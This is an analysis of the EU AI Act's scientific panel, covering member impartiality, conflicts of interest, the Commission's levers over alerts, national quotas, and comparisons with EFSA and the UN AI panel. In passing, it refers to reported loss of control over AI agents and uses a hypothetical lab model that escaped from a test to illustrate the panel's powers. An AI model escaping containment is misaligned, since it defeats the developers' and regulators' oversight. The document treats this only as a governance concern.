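A member with no tie to a competitor might still face an objection if she had two roles in the same case. In *August Wolff* (2019), the committee's lead assessor also worked for a national authority that was in a dispute with the company. A provider could raise a similar objection if the member who drafted an alert became the rapporteur on the measures, because she might be reluctant to admit that her alert was mistaken. This overlap is less serious than the one in *August Wolff*, since both roles would be part of one EU procedure, but the Secretariat could avoid the dispute by appointing someone else as rapporteur.

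The medicines cases also cast doubt on the mildest restriction in the Commission's guidance, which lets a member with a conflict discuss a matter but not vote on it. The Court rejected almost exactly this arrangement for investigators working on rival drugs. If a member had a substantial tie to a competitor, the Secretariat would have to exclude her from the discussion as well. Barring a member only from the vote might still be enough for a minor interest, because the Court requires restrictions to match the interest's importance.

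A provider might find it easier to win on a broken procedural rule than on a conflict, as D & A Pharma did. An authority that publishes rules on how it will act generally has to follow them. If the panel's rules of procedure required members to announce their conflicts at the start of each meeting, and the panel skipped this step before voting on an alert, a provider could rely on the omission without proving that any member had a conflict. The panel should therefore commit only to steps it is sure to take. Its rules should still be clear, because otherwise the Commission would find it harder to show that its guarantees were sufficient.

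### Can a strong opinion make a member biased?

A provider might also complain that a member is hostile to it, without alleging any financial interest. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and panel member, could face such a complaint. On 8 October 2026, the day before the panel's special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, he published an open letter to researchers at the leading labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that no company was prepared to build AI safely and that the labs' chief executives had not acted on the dangers they described. He also called the recent loss of control over AI agents concerning and wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable".

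A provider could build a serious case on this letter. Impartiality excludes prejudgement, and Bengio had commented on the incidents the panel was about to discuss. The panel has to judge whether a particular risk is serious enough for an alert, and someone who accepts no risk of catastrophe may have settled much of that question in advance. He also went beyond giving an opinion when he urged the companies' employees to resign. If a judge gave a company's staff that advice the day before she heard its case, she would have to withdraw. The company would not need to prove that the advice had affected her, and the Court's phrase "any legitimate doubt" covers more than doubts about money.

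The opposing argument starts from D & A Pharma, where the doubt about impartiality came from a company's commercial interest in the result. An expert who believes that a technology is dangerous gains no money when an authority agrees with her. The Court also held that objective impartiality does not depend on how the person behaved. Public statements are behaviour, so they fit better under the subjective part of the duty, where a provider must show personal prejudice. Bengio's letter criticised all the leading companies, and someone who thinks they should slow down can still conclude that a particular model is safe enough.

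His views are also less hostile to the companies than they first appear. Bengio wrote that there were real reasons to stay at a lab, including the chance to change it from within. He also reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given the UN Security Council speeches very similar to his own. If these chief executives share his concern about losing control of AI, that concern is not in itself a sign of bias against the labs.

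A rule that disqualified experts for their published opinions would also cause practical problems. People who have studied AI risk for years usually have opinions about it, and the Commission wants them on the panel because of that study. The rule would leave the panel with people who knew little or had kept quiet, and members would stop speaking in public to keep their seats. It would also have to exclude a scientist who had called the risks exaggerated, since a competitor or a campaign group could doubt her impartiality just as easily.

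The European Medicines Agency has rejected a complaint that its policy ignored scientific bias. The complaint came from BioArctic, the Swedish company whose research led to the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi. BioArctic said that after the agency had removed experts with industry ties from the neurology meetings, those who remained had publicly supported competing theories of the disease and were therefore sceptical of the drug. The agency answered that excluding experts for views they had already expressed "would not respect freedom of speech" and could go well beyond what impartiality requires. This is the closest precedent available, although it is an agency's position and not a court's.

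BioArctic had a stake in the matter, but part of its complaint deserves attention. Rules against industry ties can change the range of opinion in a group even if every remaining member is honest. The provider bar keeps out people who currently work for AI labs, who presumably trust the labs more than the average academic does. The resulting imbalance does not give any individual member a conflict of interest, so recusal cannot correct it.

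Under the medicines agency's rules, the core members of an advisory group should, as far as possible, reflect "different schools of thinking". The Court counted this among the advantages of the standing psychiatry group over a temporary one. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission should consider expertise, nationality and gender when choosing the AI panel's members, but the Regulation does not mention a range of opinions on AI risk.

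The letter alone would probably not make a panel opinion unlawful. The risk would be greater if Bengio led the work on an incident he had written about, because the provider could connect his statements to its own case. The Secretariat could reasonably give that role to someone else while letting him take part in the panel's general work. It is unclear whether he attended the special meeting.

A lab that wanted to challenge Bengio's role would do better to start with his job at LawZero than with his opinions, because a court would find it easier to treat an organisation's interest as a conflict. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in 2025. It is developing its own AI and already competes with the labs for researchers. In his letter, which was partly an appeal for staff, he wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work and that it planned to secure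 billions more. If LawZero released its AI in the EU, it could become a provider, and the provider bar might then apply to him.

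## Independence from the Commission and from governments

Panel members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of an employer or a country, and may not delegate the work. Under Article 68(4) of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must also "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" when carrying out the panel's tasks. This rules out instructions from the Commission, national governments and their own employers.

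The AI Office may still ask the panel a question and set a deadline, as long as it does not tell members what to answer. Members also have a duty to respond to requests from the Chair and the Secretariat. Because the ban covers seeking instructions as well as taking them, a rapporteur who calls an official to find out which conclusion would be welcome breaches it, even if the official refuses to say.

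The ban on taking instructions applies only to the tasks in Article 68(3). Testing a model on the Commission's behalf falls under Article 92, so the Commission can presumably instruct a member doing this. Article 68 also binds only the experts, so it does not forbid a minister to give instructions that a member is forbidden to follow.

The Act requires members to demonstrate their independence from providers, but not from the Commission or from governments. Their independence from the Commission and governments therefore depends mainly on the ban on instructions.

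### Members with ties to governments

A ministry's employee can sit on the panel. The rule against employment by a provider excludes her only if the ministry is a provider, and even then she may be eligible if her job could not affect her independence. The European Commission says some members work in organisations "linked to the public sector". Excluding them would probably have deprived the panel of expertise, since public institutes do much of the work on subjects such as cyber defence.

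A panel member who works for a national cybersecurity agency might have to vote on an alert about a model from her country's leading AI company. Her minister might want the alert to fail. She is not allowed to take instructions from him, but she can guess what he wants, and his department may influence her promotion. A secret ballot would help because her employer could not find out how she had voted. The Implementing Regulation leaves such voting rules to the panel's rules of procedure.

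Her CV would show the job, but her declaration of interests may not, because the question on employment, read literally, does not cover salaried work for public bodies.

Governments also had some influence over who joined the panel. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, wrote that the member states had to approve the Implementing Regulation and used this power to obtain national quotas. Zenner, who works for a Member of the European Parliament, urged the Commission not to "blindly trust the member states' recommendations" of candidates. The call also let candidates submit a statement from a public authority about their scientific expertise. The Commission made the final choice, but a member chosen partly because of her government's support may hesitate to displease it.

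### The Commission's levers

A government can influence the panel mainly through individual members. The European Commission has formal powers over the panel as a whole, which it set out in its own Implementing Regulation.

| Lever | What the Commission or its staff can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Write the criteria, set the number of seats and choose the members | It must hold a public call and consult the Board on the number |
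| Renewal | Decide who serves another two years | None stated |
| Dismissal | Remove a member who no longer meets the conditions on independence or confidentiality | Disagreeing with the Commission is not a ground |
| Chair and Vice-Chair | Appoint both | The panel recommends them by a simple majority |
| Secretariat | Provide the staff, who also manage conflicts of interest | None stated |
| Rules of procedure | Propose them and withhold agreement | The panel must adopt them |
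| Tasks | Choose the rapporteur and contributors | It must consult the Chair |
| Information requests | Refuse to ask a provider for documents | The AI Office must give the panel reasons and report to the Board |
| Alerts | Close an alert without acting on it | The AI Office has two weeks from a complete alert |

The Regulation does not specify whether the Commission must accept the panel's recommendation for Chair. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as Chair and Nicolas Moës as Vice-Chair, and both now hold those posts. The choice of Chair matters because the Commission consults the Chair on every appointment to a task, and only the Chair can ask the Secretariat for a hearing.

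The prospect of renewal may influence members more than the threat of dismissal. Dismissing a member requires a ground and would attract attention, but the Commission can leave someone out of the next panel without a ground, and hardly anyone would notice. A member who hopes to stay after June 2028 therefore has a reason to remain on good terms with the AI Office. The effect is probably modest, since most members have careers elsewhere and the seat pays little.

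The Secretariat's role is awkward because some of its staff belong to the office that the panel may want to criticise. The Secretariat also handles conflicts of interest, and a recused member in effect counts as a vote against an alert. If it excluded several of a provider's critics, it could block an alert without taking a position on it. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but the Regulation gives no one outside the Commission the job of reviewing recusals.

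### Who pays for the panel's work

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper that proposes an independent body to judge how AI companies account for their safety decisions, tests independence by who can remove members and who pays them. The Commission can remove the panel's members and also pays them.

Under Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation, members receive a fee only for work they do as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks the AI Office has requested. They are not paid for attending meetings, commenting on drafts or voting. A rapporteur whom the Commission appoints for an alert also receives no fee if the AI Office did not request the alert. The Commission reimburses travel for all the panel's activities, within its budget, but pays for meals and hotels only where the Secretariat considers it appropriate.

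The Commission has a good reason for this rule, because without it the panel's sixty members could assign themselves work at public expense. But the rule favours the AI Office's questions over the panel's own, which members have to fit around their jobs.

The lack of pay also affects who does the work. A professor may have some freedom to spend time on an alert, but a freelancer who does so loses income. A non-profit that campaigns on AI risk might let an employee draft one during working hours. Even if the non-profit doesn't tell her what to write, it influences which risks the panel examines by paying for her time. A small budget for own-initiative work, which a majority of the panel could allocate, would reduce both problems.

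### If the panel thinks the AI Office is too lenient

An authority can be lenient for reasons unrelated to a provider's money. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in autumn 2026 Axel Voss, the Member of the European Parliament for whom Zenner works, said enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. The newsletter also summarised a New York Times report that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. The Commission's leaders had also yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The Office has another reason for caution because it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

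Suppose a lab tells the AI Office that it has fixed the weakness that let its model escape from a test, and the AI Office accepts the answer and ends its inquiry. If forty panel members think the fix is inadequate, they have several options, but they can't force the AI Office to act.

| Step | What the panel can do alone | Where the Commission can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the lab's documents | Authorise a request with 20 votes | It can decline to appoint a rapporteur, refuse the request or deny access |
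| Hold a hearing | Have three members ask the Chair for one | The Secretariat can decline to organise it |
| Issue an alert | Draft it and adopt it with 31 votes | It cannot stop the vote, but it can close the alert |
| Write an opinion | Start one on its own initiative | The Secretariat can withhold all or part of it from publication |

The alert is the panel's strongest option because the Commission cannot prevent it. The forty members can draft it unpaid, using public evidence and their own tests, and they have nine more votes than they need. The AI Office must then evaluate it, but the Office may extend the deadline by asking for more information, and the Regulation does not limit how often. If the Office closes the alert, no rule forbids the panel from sending another about the same model, though a repeat without new evidence would probably fail too.

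*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on how authorities can halt AI systems, concludes that the panel can raise concerns but cannot on its own compel access or require action on its findings. The rules on documents support this. Even if the AI Office agrees that a request is necessary and proportionate, the Regulation says only that the Office "may" prepare a decision to obtain the information. The duty to give reasons for a refusal does not expressly cover a request that the Office finds justified but never acts on.

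The Board is a weaker check on alerts than on information requests. The AI Office has to inform the Board of an alert only before taking measures, so it could close an alert without telling the member states that the panel had sent it. The panel's Chair could raise the matter with them informally. The panel's leaders attended the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according to Uuk, although confidentiality would limit what they could say there.

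### What the panel can make public

The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The Regulation does not define these interests. If the Commission counted good relations with the United States among them, the Secretariat might withhold an opinion that criticised the Commission's treatment of an American lab.

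The European Commission's call describes the exceptions more broadly, as every public or private interest protected by the EU's law on access to documents. That law protects investigations, among other things, so the Secretariat could argue that publishing an opinion would harm an open case. The argument is weaker in this example because the AI Office has already ended its inquiry.

Alerts are probably not among the documents to be published. The Regulation mentions only "opinions or recommendations", and the call lists "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" separately. Members who want the public to know their view could therefore write an opinion alongside the alert. An opinion on how to test whether a lab has fixed a containment failure would clearly fall within the panel's tasks. The Secretariat could more easily object to an opinion that only called the AI Office too lenient.

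The panel could also put the matter on record by holding a hearing and inviting the lab, its critics and independent testers. The rule on publishing a hearing's conclusions, unlike the rule on opinions, has no exception for confidentiality. But under the call, hearings take place "in agreement with the Secretariat", so the AI Office's staff could probably block one.

Individual members can also speak in public, as Bengio did in October. A member may publish her own analysis of the lab's model if she relies on public information. She takes a greater risk if she reveals that the panel sent an alert and the AI Office closed it, because the alert's existence may be confidential. The call allows the Commission to dismiss members who breach professional secrecy "in the opinion of the Commission", so the Commission would be judging a disclosure that could embarrass it.

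She could instead complain to the European Ombudsman about how the AI Office handled the alert, but the Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy.

### Why the panel's advice does not bind the Commission

The usual defence of this design is that experts should advise and an accountable authority should decide. The European Parliament can remove the Commission, and providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The panel's members are unelected, and many have no training in the questions of law and proportionality that a fine or ban also involves. Paskalev (2012) warned that "science-based" regulation in practice makes political authorities defer to obscure scientific bodies that have even less legitimacy than they do.

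EU case law supports the division. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on rulings about additives in animal feed, explains that independent experts must assess a risk so that the competent public authority can decide what to do. According to a summary on Lexploria, the Court of Justice held in a case about the Commission's failure to act that the Commission needs enough discretion and time in "delicate and controversial cases" to have the science re-examined. An automatic duty to act on every alert would remove that discretion and time. It would also give providers a stronger reason to challenge members' impartiality, since 31 votes would be enough to trigger a sanction.

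This is a good argument against making alerts binding, but it does not justify closing them without explanation. The Parliament cannot hold the Commission to account over an alert it does not know about. The Commission would still make the decision if the AI Office had to give the panel and the Board its reasons for closing an alert.

In 2024, ICCL asked for the Commission to publish the AI Office's decisions on the panel's requests, with reasons, as long as this did not harm the panel's ongoing work. The final text requires neither publication of those decisions nor reasons for closing an alert. Publication could be unfair to a provider if the alert proved wrong, but the Commission could delay publication or remove the provider's name. Giving reasons privately to the panel and the Board would carry much less of that risk.

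### How the food safety authority protects its experts

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) shows how the EU can give scientific advisers more independence without letting them make the final decision. EFSA assesses risks from food, pesticides and animal feed through panels of outside scientists. The Commission and the member states then decide what to allow.

EFSA's experts make much the same personal promise as the AI panel's members. They have a legal duty to act independently, which they confirm in a written commitment (EFSA, 2007). The main difference is that EFSA is a separate body with its own staff, so its scientists do not depend on a secretariat inside the Commission. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (European Parliament and Council, 2002) gives EFSA the task "to express independently its own conclusions".

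EFSA's Management Board appoints the members of EFSA's scientific panels on a proposal from the Executive Director, under rules reproduced in EFSA's *Comparative Table Rules of Procedure of the Scientific Committee*. The Commission and national governments have seats on the board, so the process is not free of politics, but the Commission cannot choose the scientists alone. Each panel elects its own chair and two vice-chairs. Commission officials may attend meetings and provide information if invited, but they may not try to influence the discussion. This rule restrains the officials, unlike the AI Act's ban on instructions.

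EFSA also records minority opinions. If 25 members of the AI panel voted for an alert and the alert failed, the Regulation would not require anyone to record their reasons. Outsiders can also follow EFSA's discussions more easily. EFSA's *132nd Plenary meeting of the Scientific Committee* (2026) links to the agenda and minutes, but the list of documents that the AI panel's Secretariat must publish includes neither.

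A panel's opinion can bind EFSA. Under an earlier pesticides law, the plant health panel's opinion settled the questions EFSA put to it, subject to EFSA's overall assessment of the substance, according to a case summary on vLex. The opinion did not bind the Commission. EFSA's stronger guarantees therefore concern who produces the science and whether outsiders can see it, and they are compatible with the argument that accountable authorities should make the decisions.

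A similar body for AI would need a budget, staff and new legislation. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) suggested an EU AI agency independent of the Commission, but the legislators put enforcement inside the Commission. Some of EFSA's protections would cost almost nothing. The Commission could amend the Implementing Regulation to let members elect their Chair, as members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum already elect their co-chairs. The panel could add minority opinions and published minutes to its rules of procedure, if the Secretariat agreed.

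## Finding qualified experts without industry ties

The scientific panel needs people who understand the most advanced AI models but do not work for the companies that build them. Those companies employ many of the people who know the models best. Hundreds of people applied by the deadline of 14 September 2025, and the Commission filled all 60 seats, so the known figures do not show a shortage of candidates. The Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, and its announcement did not explain why it took that long.

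### Applications and the delay

According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, as well as expertise in general-purpose models, the impact of AI, or a related field such as cybersecurity or measuring computing power. The Commission asked for 60 members, the most that the Implementing Regulation allows. It could have chosen fewer after consulting the Board, so it presumably expected enough good candidates.

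Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who criticised the member states' influence on the selection, wrote at the end of October 2025 that the call had attracted "hundreds of applicants" and given the Commission a strong pool. The Commission's announcement and its page on the panel give no total. One in five applicants got a seat if 300 people applied, or one in fifteen if 900 did.

Even an exact total of applicants would be a poor measure of the supply of suitable people. It would include applicants who knew nothing about advanced models or still worked for a provider, and leave out lab employees who were unwilling to resign just to apply. The reserve list is a better measure because, under the Implementing Regulation, it includes every applicant who met the criteria but did not get a seat. Two hundred names would mean the Commission had plenty of choice, while five would mean it had only just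 found enough people. The Commission's page on the panel does not give the number of people on the list.

The 260 days between the close of applications and the announcement of the panel are weak evidence of a shortage of qualified experts. The Commission has to appoint members through a public call, so it could not simply have used that time to approach more candidates. If too few applicants had qualified, it would have had to leave seats empty or open another call.

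The Advisory Forum was just as late. Companies may sit on it, so the provider bar cannot explain its delay. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, 30 organisations and five individuals complained that the Commission had not announced the Forum's members seven months after the call for members closed. They had asked the AI Office several times about the timetable without getting a sufficient answer. Both calls closed in September 2025 and the Commission announced both bodies on the same day, so a shared cause such as a lack of staff seems more likely than a lack of independent experts. But the Forum may have been ready earlier, and the Commission may have held back the news until it had chosen the panel.

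The independence rules may have caused part of the delay. Officials had to check hundreds of declarations for conflicts and put together a group that met the quotas. They also needed an updated declaration from each person before appointing them or adding them to the reserve list. This takes time even if nearly everyone passes, so a slow selection does not mean that independent experts were rare.

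### The national quotas

The Commission also had to consider nationality when choosing experts. Under Article 3(4) of the Implementing Regulation, the panel should have between one and three nationals from each of the 27 EU countries and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Those three countries take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

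The European Commission publishes each member's nationality, so anyone can check the result.

| Rule | Requirement for 60 seats | The first panel |
|---|---|---|
| EU and EEA nationals | At least 48 | 49, of whom 47 are EU nationals |
| Nationals of other countries | At most 12 | 11 |
| Countries with at least one member | All 30, with exceptions | 29, all except Liechtenstein |
| Members per EU or EEA country | At most three | Seven countries have three |

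Seven countries have three members each: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each.

Liechtenstein's absence does not necessarily breach the rule. A country is entitled to a member only if someone from there applied and met the criteria, and the Commission can still cover the relevant areas of expertise. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 inhabitants and may well have had no qualified applicant.

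The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Commission could appoint a fourth national of one country to fill a gap in expertise. In Article 3(4), the exceptions follow both the minimum and the maximum, so they could apply to either. But Recital 4 allows no more than three "in any event". The four-fifths rule has no exceptions.

Swiss nationals do not count towards the four-fifths, because the Regulation includes members of EFTA, a trade association, only if they are also in the EEA, and Switzerland is not. The panel's Swiss member, Vincent Lenders, therefore holds one of the seats open to the rest of the world. Switzerland's status often causes confusion, partly because the Commission's 2025 press release refers loosely to the members of EFTA, which include Switzerland. Zenner also counted it among the countries whose nationals fill the four-fifths.

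Zenner thought the quotas would lower the panel's quality. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for this work, and he urged the Commission to use the exception for expertise. The Commission nonetheless found a member from every EU country. This does not settle whether he was right, because the Commission does not publish how candidates ranked, and a stronger fourth candidate from Germany or Italy may be on the reserve list.

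The Commission filled only 11 of the 12 seats open to other nationalities. If an EU member left and the best replacement were American, the Commission could therefore appoint them and still have the 48 EU and EEA nationals the panel needs. If a second EU member then left, the replacement would have to be an EU or EEA national.

The quotas count members by nationality, regardless of where they work. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, listed ten of its researchers who sit on the panel. One of them, Alessandro Abate, counts as Italian but works at the University of Oxford. Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi work in Tübingen, Germany, but count towards the limit on outsiders because they are Ukrainian and Egyptian. Counting by nationality made the quotas easier to meet, since a small country's seat can go to someone who left it years ago. It also means the quotas do little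 to ensure that members know how AI is used in each country.

ELLIS described its members as "representing" their countries, but panel members serve in a personal capacity.

### Two views of industry ties

ICCL and Zenner both wanted a panel that could challenge the AI companies, but they disagreed about who could do that. In September 2024, ICCL asked for a panel free of conflicts and expected enough excellent academics to qualify. A year later, without mentioning ICCL, Zenner wrote that the best people in the field often have "touchpoints with industry", such as research grants, policy work or contracts to test models by attacking them. He considered such ties acceptable if the panel also had "a decent number" of experts without them and was impartial as a group.

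Neither of them gave a figure for how common these ties are. ICCL cited four works, published between 1998 and 2021, on the influence of money over researchers and expert witnesses. They include a comparison of large technology companies with the tobacco industry and a Wall Street Journal investigation of Google's payments to professors. But the letter doesn't give the share of AI researchers with industry funding, in Europe or overall. It also relied on Kanter's remark that neutral academics are becoming rare, and noted that a former chief economist of the Commission had made the same point. Kanter was speaking about several fields at a competition law conference, so his remark doesn't measure how rare neutral academics are in AI research.

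ICCL expected enough candidates because the Commission and the member states fund the best academics. But that does not follow, since publicly funded researchers can also have private funding. For example, the Umeå University researchers who criticised the UN's AI panel disclosed grants from both the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. A foundation is usually not a provider, but a professor could just as easily combine an EU grant with one from an AI company. Supporting ICCL's claim would require knowing how many publicly funded researchers have no company funding.

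Zenner's claim is more plausible for experts in testing models than for experts in law or in measuring computing power. Anyone can test a released model by paying for access, but testing one before release requires the developer's agreement, which gives testers more reason to deal with labs. But even if every leading evaluator had worked with a lab, the Commission could still insist on members without industry ties for the rest of the panel's work.

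Companies can afford to fund the best researchers, so industry money may go to talented people without affecting their judgement. Companies may also prefer researchers who already agree with them. Either practice would give the best-known experts more industry ties than the average academic, so counting ties would not show why those experts have them. The reason matters a great deal for how much to trust them.

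### How many members with ties the panel can afford

Zenner's idea of a panel that is impartial "as a group" works better for general advice than for cases against a company. When the panel is designing a test for all models, members with ties to different labs may notice when a proposal favours someone else's lab, and members without ties can judge between them. In a case about one company, the Commission cannot rely on that balance, because under *D & A Pharma* one member's conflict of interest can compromise the procedure.

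A panel with many members tied to industry would need many recusals. Suppose 40 of the 60 members had research grants from five leading labs, eight members per lab. If the eight tied to one lab stepped aside from an alert about it, 52 members could vote, and the alert would still need 31 votes.

| Who steps aside in a case about one lab | Members left | Result for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Only the eight members tied to that lab | 52 | Possible if 60% of them agree |
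| All 40, because the other labs are competitors | 20 | Impossible |

The case in the second row is realistic, since a member funded by a competitor may gain from a decision against the lab. If the Secretariat took the stricter approach, the panel would need at least 31 members without a significant tie to any leading lab. With only 31, all of them would have to agree, and scientists rarely agree unanimously about an uncertain risk, so the panel would need far more. Zenner's "decent number" should therefore be a large majority of the panel, which brings his position closer to ICCL's than it first appears.

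ICCL's position has a drawback too, because a stricter rule would make the national quotas harder to meet. The table shows the chance that a country would have had no eligible applicant left if the Commission had excluded everyone with any industry funding. These chances were calculated on the assumption that one applicant's funding does not affect another's.

| Qualified applicants from the country | If 30% have industry funding | If 50% do | If 80% do |
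|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 11% |

Fourteen EU countries have only one member on the panel. Using hypothetical figures, if each of these countries had five qualified applicants and half of all applicants had industry funding, the Commission could expect to find someone eligible from nearly all of them. If each had two qualified applicants and 80% of all applicants had industry funding, about nine of the 14 would have no eligible applicant.

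The Regulation would let the Commission leave those countries out, so a strict rule would not have made the panel impossible. But the Commission would still have needed 48 EU and EEA nationals without industry ties, with no more than three from each country, so they would have had to come from at least 16 countries. The length of the reserve list matters so much because whether those countries could have supplied enough experts depends on the number of qualified applicants.

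A full panel can also have too few experts in one subject. Suppose only five members know enough about biological risks to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Two have grants from the lab under review, and one has a grant from its main competitor. That leaves two members without such ties, one fewer than the rapporteur and two contributors the Regulation provides for. The Commission could appoint a member from another field or do without the second contributor, but neither would be ideal in a case that might lead to a ban.

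ICCL and Zenner wrote before the Commission had chosen anyone, so neither could use the best evidence, the results of the selection. The Commission now knows how many applicants had the required expertise, how many of those failed on independence and how many it appointed with restrictions. It could publish these totals without naming anyone. If few qualified applicants failed on independence, ICCL's confidence would look justified, at least under the existing rule. If many did, that would support Zenner's view that expertise and industry ties tend to go together.

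The panel's 60 members had to meet the final rule, which bars certain jobs and contracts, rather than ICCL's stricter standard of no conflicts at all. Some may have ties that ICCL would have considered disqualifying, so filling the panel did not by itself prove ICCL right.

### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission says that most panel members work in academia and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society, but it gives no numbers. Its June 2026 announcement also mentioned experience in "frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact". Some members therefore have industry experience, presumably from earlier jobs, but the announcement does not show how many do or whether they worked for AI developers.

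The Commission's categories have no separate place for evaluators whose organisations test models for labs. A testing organisation could fall under "independent research" whether a lab, a foundation or a government pays for its tests. Zenner considered independent evaluators essential to the panel, but ICCL would have reason to worry about any whose employer depends on the labs for work.

Announcements by employers and research networks identify the posts of 14 members. ELLIS named ten, and the University of Cambridge named two more from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The others appear in the United Nations' *Panel Members* and in *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

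| Member | Nationality | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Abate | Italy | University of Oxford |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | Egypt | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen AI Center |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Ukraine | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen AI Center |
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Université de Montréal, LawZero, Mila (founder) |
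| Sebastian Cygert | Poland | Gdańsk University of Technology, NASK National Research Institute |
| Javier Del Ser | Spain | TECNALIA, University of the Basque Country |
| Mario Fritz | Germany | CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, Saarland University |
| Fredrik Heintz | Sweden | Linköping University |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Spain | University of Cambridge |
| Zhijing Jin | China | University of Toronto, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems |
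| Mantas Mazeika | Lithuania | Center for AI Safety |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Chair) | Ireland | University of Cambridge |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi | Italy | University of Cambridge |
| Maarten de Rijke | Netherlands | Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, University of Amsterdam |

Eleven of the 14 members have a university post, but this is weak evidence about the other 46, because academic organisations published most of the announcements. The announcements also cover members' jobs but not their interests, so they cannot be used to count how many members once worked at a lab, own shares in one or receive money from a provider. That count requires the declarations of interests in the Commission's PDF. Members with a university post may also have interests to declare.

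Eight of the 14 are linked to more than one organisation, which is common in research but makes independence harder to check. Each organisation may have its own funders and its own contracts with AI companies, and may itself count as a provider. An official who checked only a member's main university could miss a relevant tie through another organisation.

The members' workplaces are also more concentrated than their nationalities. The panel includes three current researchers from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre and two former members, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. These five have five different nationalities, so they count as diverse under the quotas. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced another three members, from Egypt, Ukraine and China.

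Concentration matters because colleagues often share funders. If a lab gave the Leverhulme Centre a large grant, all three of the Centre's current researchers on the panel, including the Chair, might have to step aside from a case about that lab. The remaining 57 members could still issue an alert. The Implementing Regulation does not limit the number of members from one institution. Such a limit would be easy to add, but it could exclude good candidates in a field with few leading research groups.

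Mazeika's work shows that an expert can have a conflict of interest without taking industry money. According to CAIS, he contributed to WMDP, a benchmark for measuring and reducing the malicious use of AI models. The panel helps the AI Office develop benchmarks, so his experience is directly useful. But if the Office asked whether to adopt WMDP, he would have a professional reason to favor it. The Secretariat could let him explain how the benchmark works and leave the recommendation to others.

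Most experts on model evaluation will eventually face a conflict of interest, because they became experts by inventing the methods that the panel has to assess. Excluding everyone with such a conflict would leave few people who understand the methods. Banning industry ties would not remove the conflict, since researchers can be attached to their own work even if they receive no money for it.

Some employers also have policy goals. CAIS wrote that it wants safety research to shape how powerful AI is governed, and that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within that objective". This is not improper, but a provider might see such an organisation much as ICCL sees a company that funds professors. The main difference is that a company stands to gain financially from a favourable decision.

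### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began work amid a dispute, before its critics were satisfied about its independence. Bengio sits on both panels and co-chairs the UN one with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The UN panel's funders attracted criticism almost as soon as it published its preliminary report. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues wrote that the panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of the funding. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. On 25 September, Ahmed reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times, a British news outlet, exposed the panel's close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the panel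 had assessed.

If the UN treats a reasonable perception of bias as a conflict, as the EU does, it could acknowledge the conflicts without admitting bias and still maintain that the panel's findings were sound. But the acknowledgement came after a journalist's investigation, which is a bad way for the public to learn about a panel's interests.

| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The Commission chooses from applicants | UN member states appoint from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
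| Members from the private sector | Possible, but not from AI providers | Yes |
| Funding | The Commission's budget | Three governments and a private fund |
| Individual declarations of interests | Published | None when Tucker and colleagues wrote |
| Main output | Advice on enforcing the AI Act, including alerts | Reports for governments |

The EU panel is less exposed to this criticism because it does not depend on donors, though its members' employers may. Anyone could repeat the Byline Times exercise for the EU panel by looking up the investments of the funders named in the members' declarations. The AI Office would do well to try this before a journalist or a provider's lawyer does.

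The UN's difficulties began with the founding document of its AI panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the document did not set out how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the international panels on climate change and biodiversity, by contrast, all member governments meet to decide on rules that cover conflicts of interest. The EU gave its AI panel binding rules on independence 15 months before appointing anyone, so applicants knew most of the conditions in advance.

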